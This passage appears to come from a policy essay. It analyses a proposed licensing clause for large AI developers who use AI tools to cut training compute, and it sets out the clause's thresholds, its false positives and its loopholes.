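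The fourth paragraph stops a developer from dividing a large gain into small ones. AlphaEvolve's 1% cut in Gemini's training time wouldn't need a licence by itself, but the sixth such cut in a year would, because six of them together cut the time by 5.9%. Most large developers would pass 5% every year, so they would apply for a licence at the start.

The clause applies whether or not a person asked the AI for help. By contrast, the AI Incident Reporting Act, a June 2026 bill quoted by the Institute for Progress, would require reports about internal models that can "materially accelerate or automate" AI research "when unprompted". All five tools work at someone's request, so that wording probably wouldn't cover them.

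The clause would wrongly catch some harmless tools. Suppose a large developer trains a small model to find near-duplicate web pages in its training data. Removing them shortens the data by 8% without making the finished model worse. The number of operations is roughly proportional to the length of the data, so it also falls by about 8%, and the developer needs a licence. Yet such filters are routine, and this one does nothing to make a model more autonomous. The legislature could exempt filters, but then a laboratory might call its training-data model a filter, since grading answers is also a way of choosing what a model learns from.

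The clause would also miss a much more important tool. A ten-person laboratory could run a training-code optimiser on eight H100s and find an algorithm that halves the operations in a training run. It would have used about 10^21 FLOP, a ten-thousandth of the threshold for a large developer, so it would need no licence. If it published the algorithm, engineers at a large developer could write the new code by hand from the paper. The large developer wouldn't have used AI for capability work, so it wouldn't need a licence for the change either.

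Lowering the threshold to 10^21 FLOP would cover anyone with roughly $250,000 worth of chips, including many university departments. Alternatively, a regulator could review every new method before a large developer trains with it. That would cover the algorithm, but also methods that people found without AI, so the clause would become a limit on research like MIRI's.
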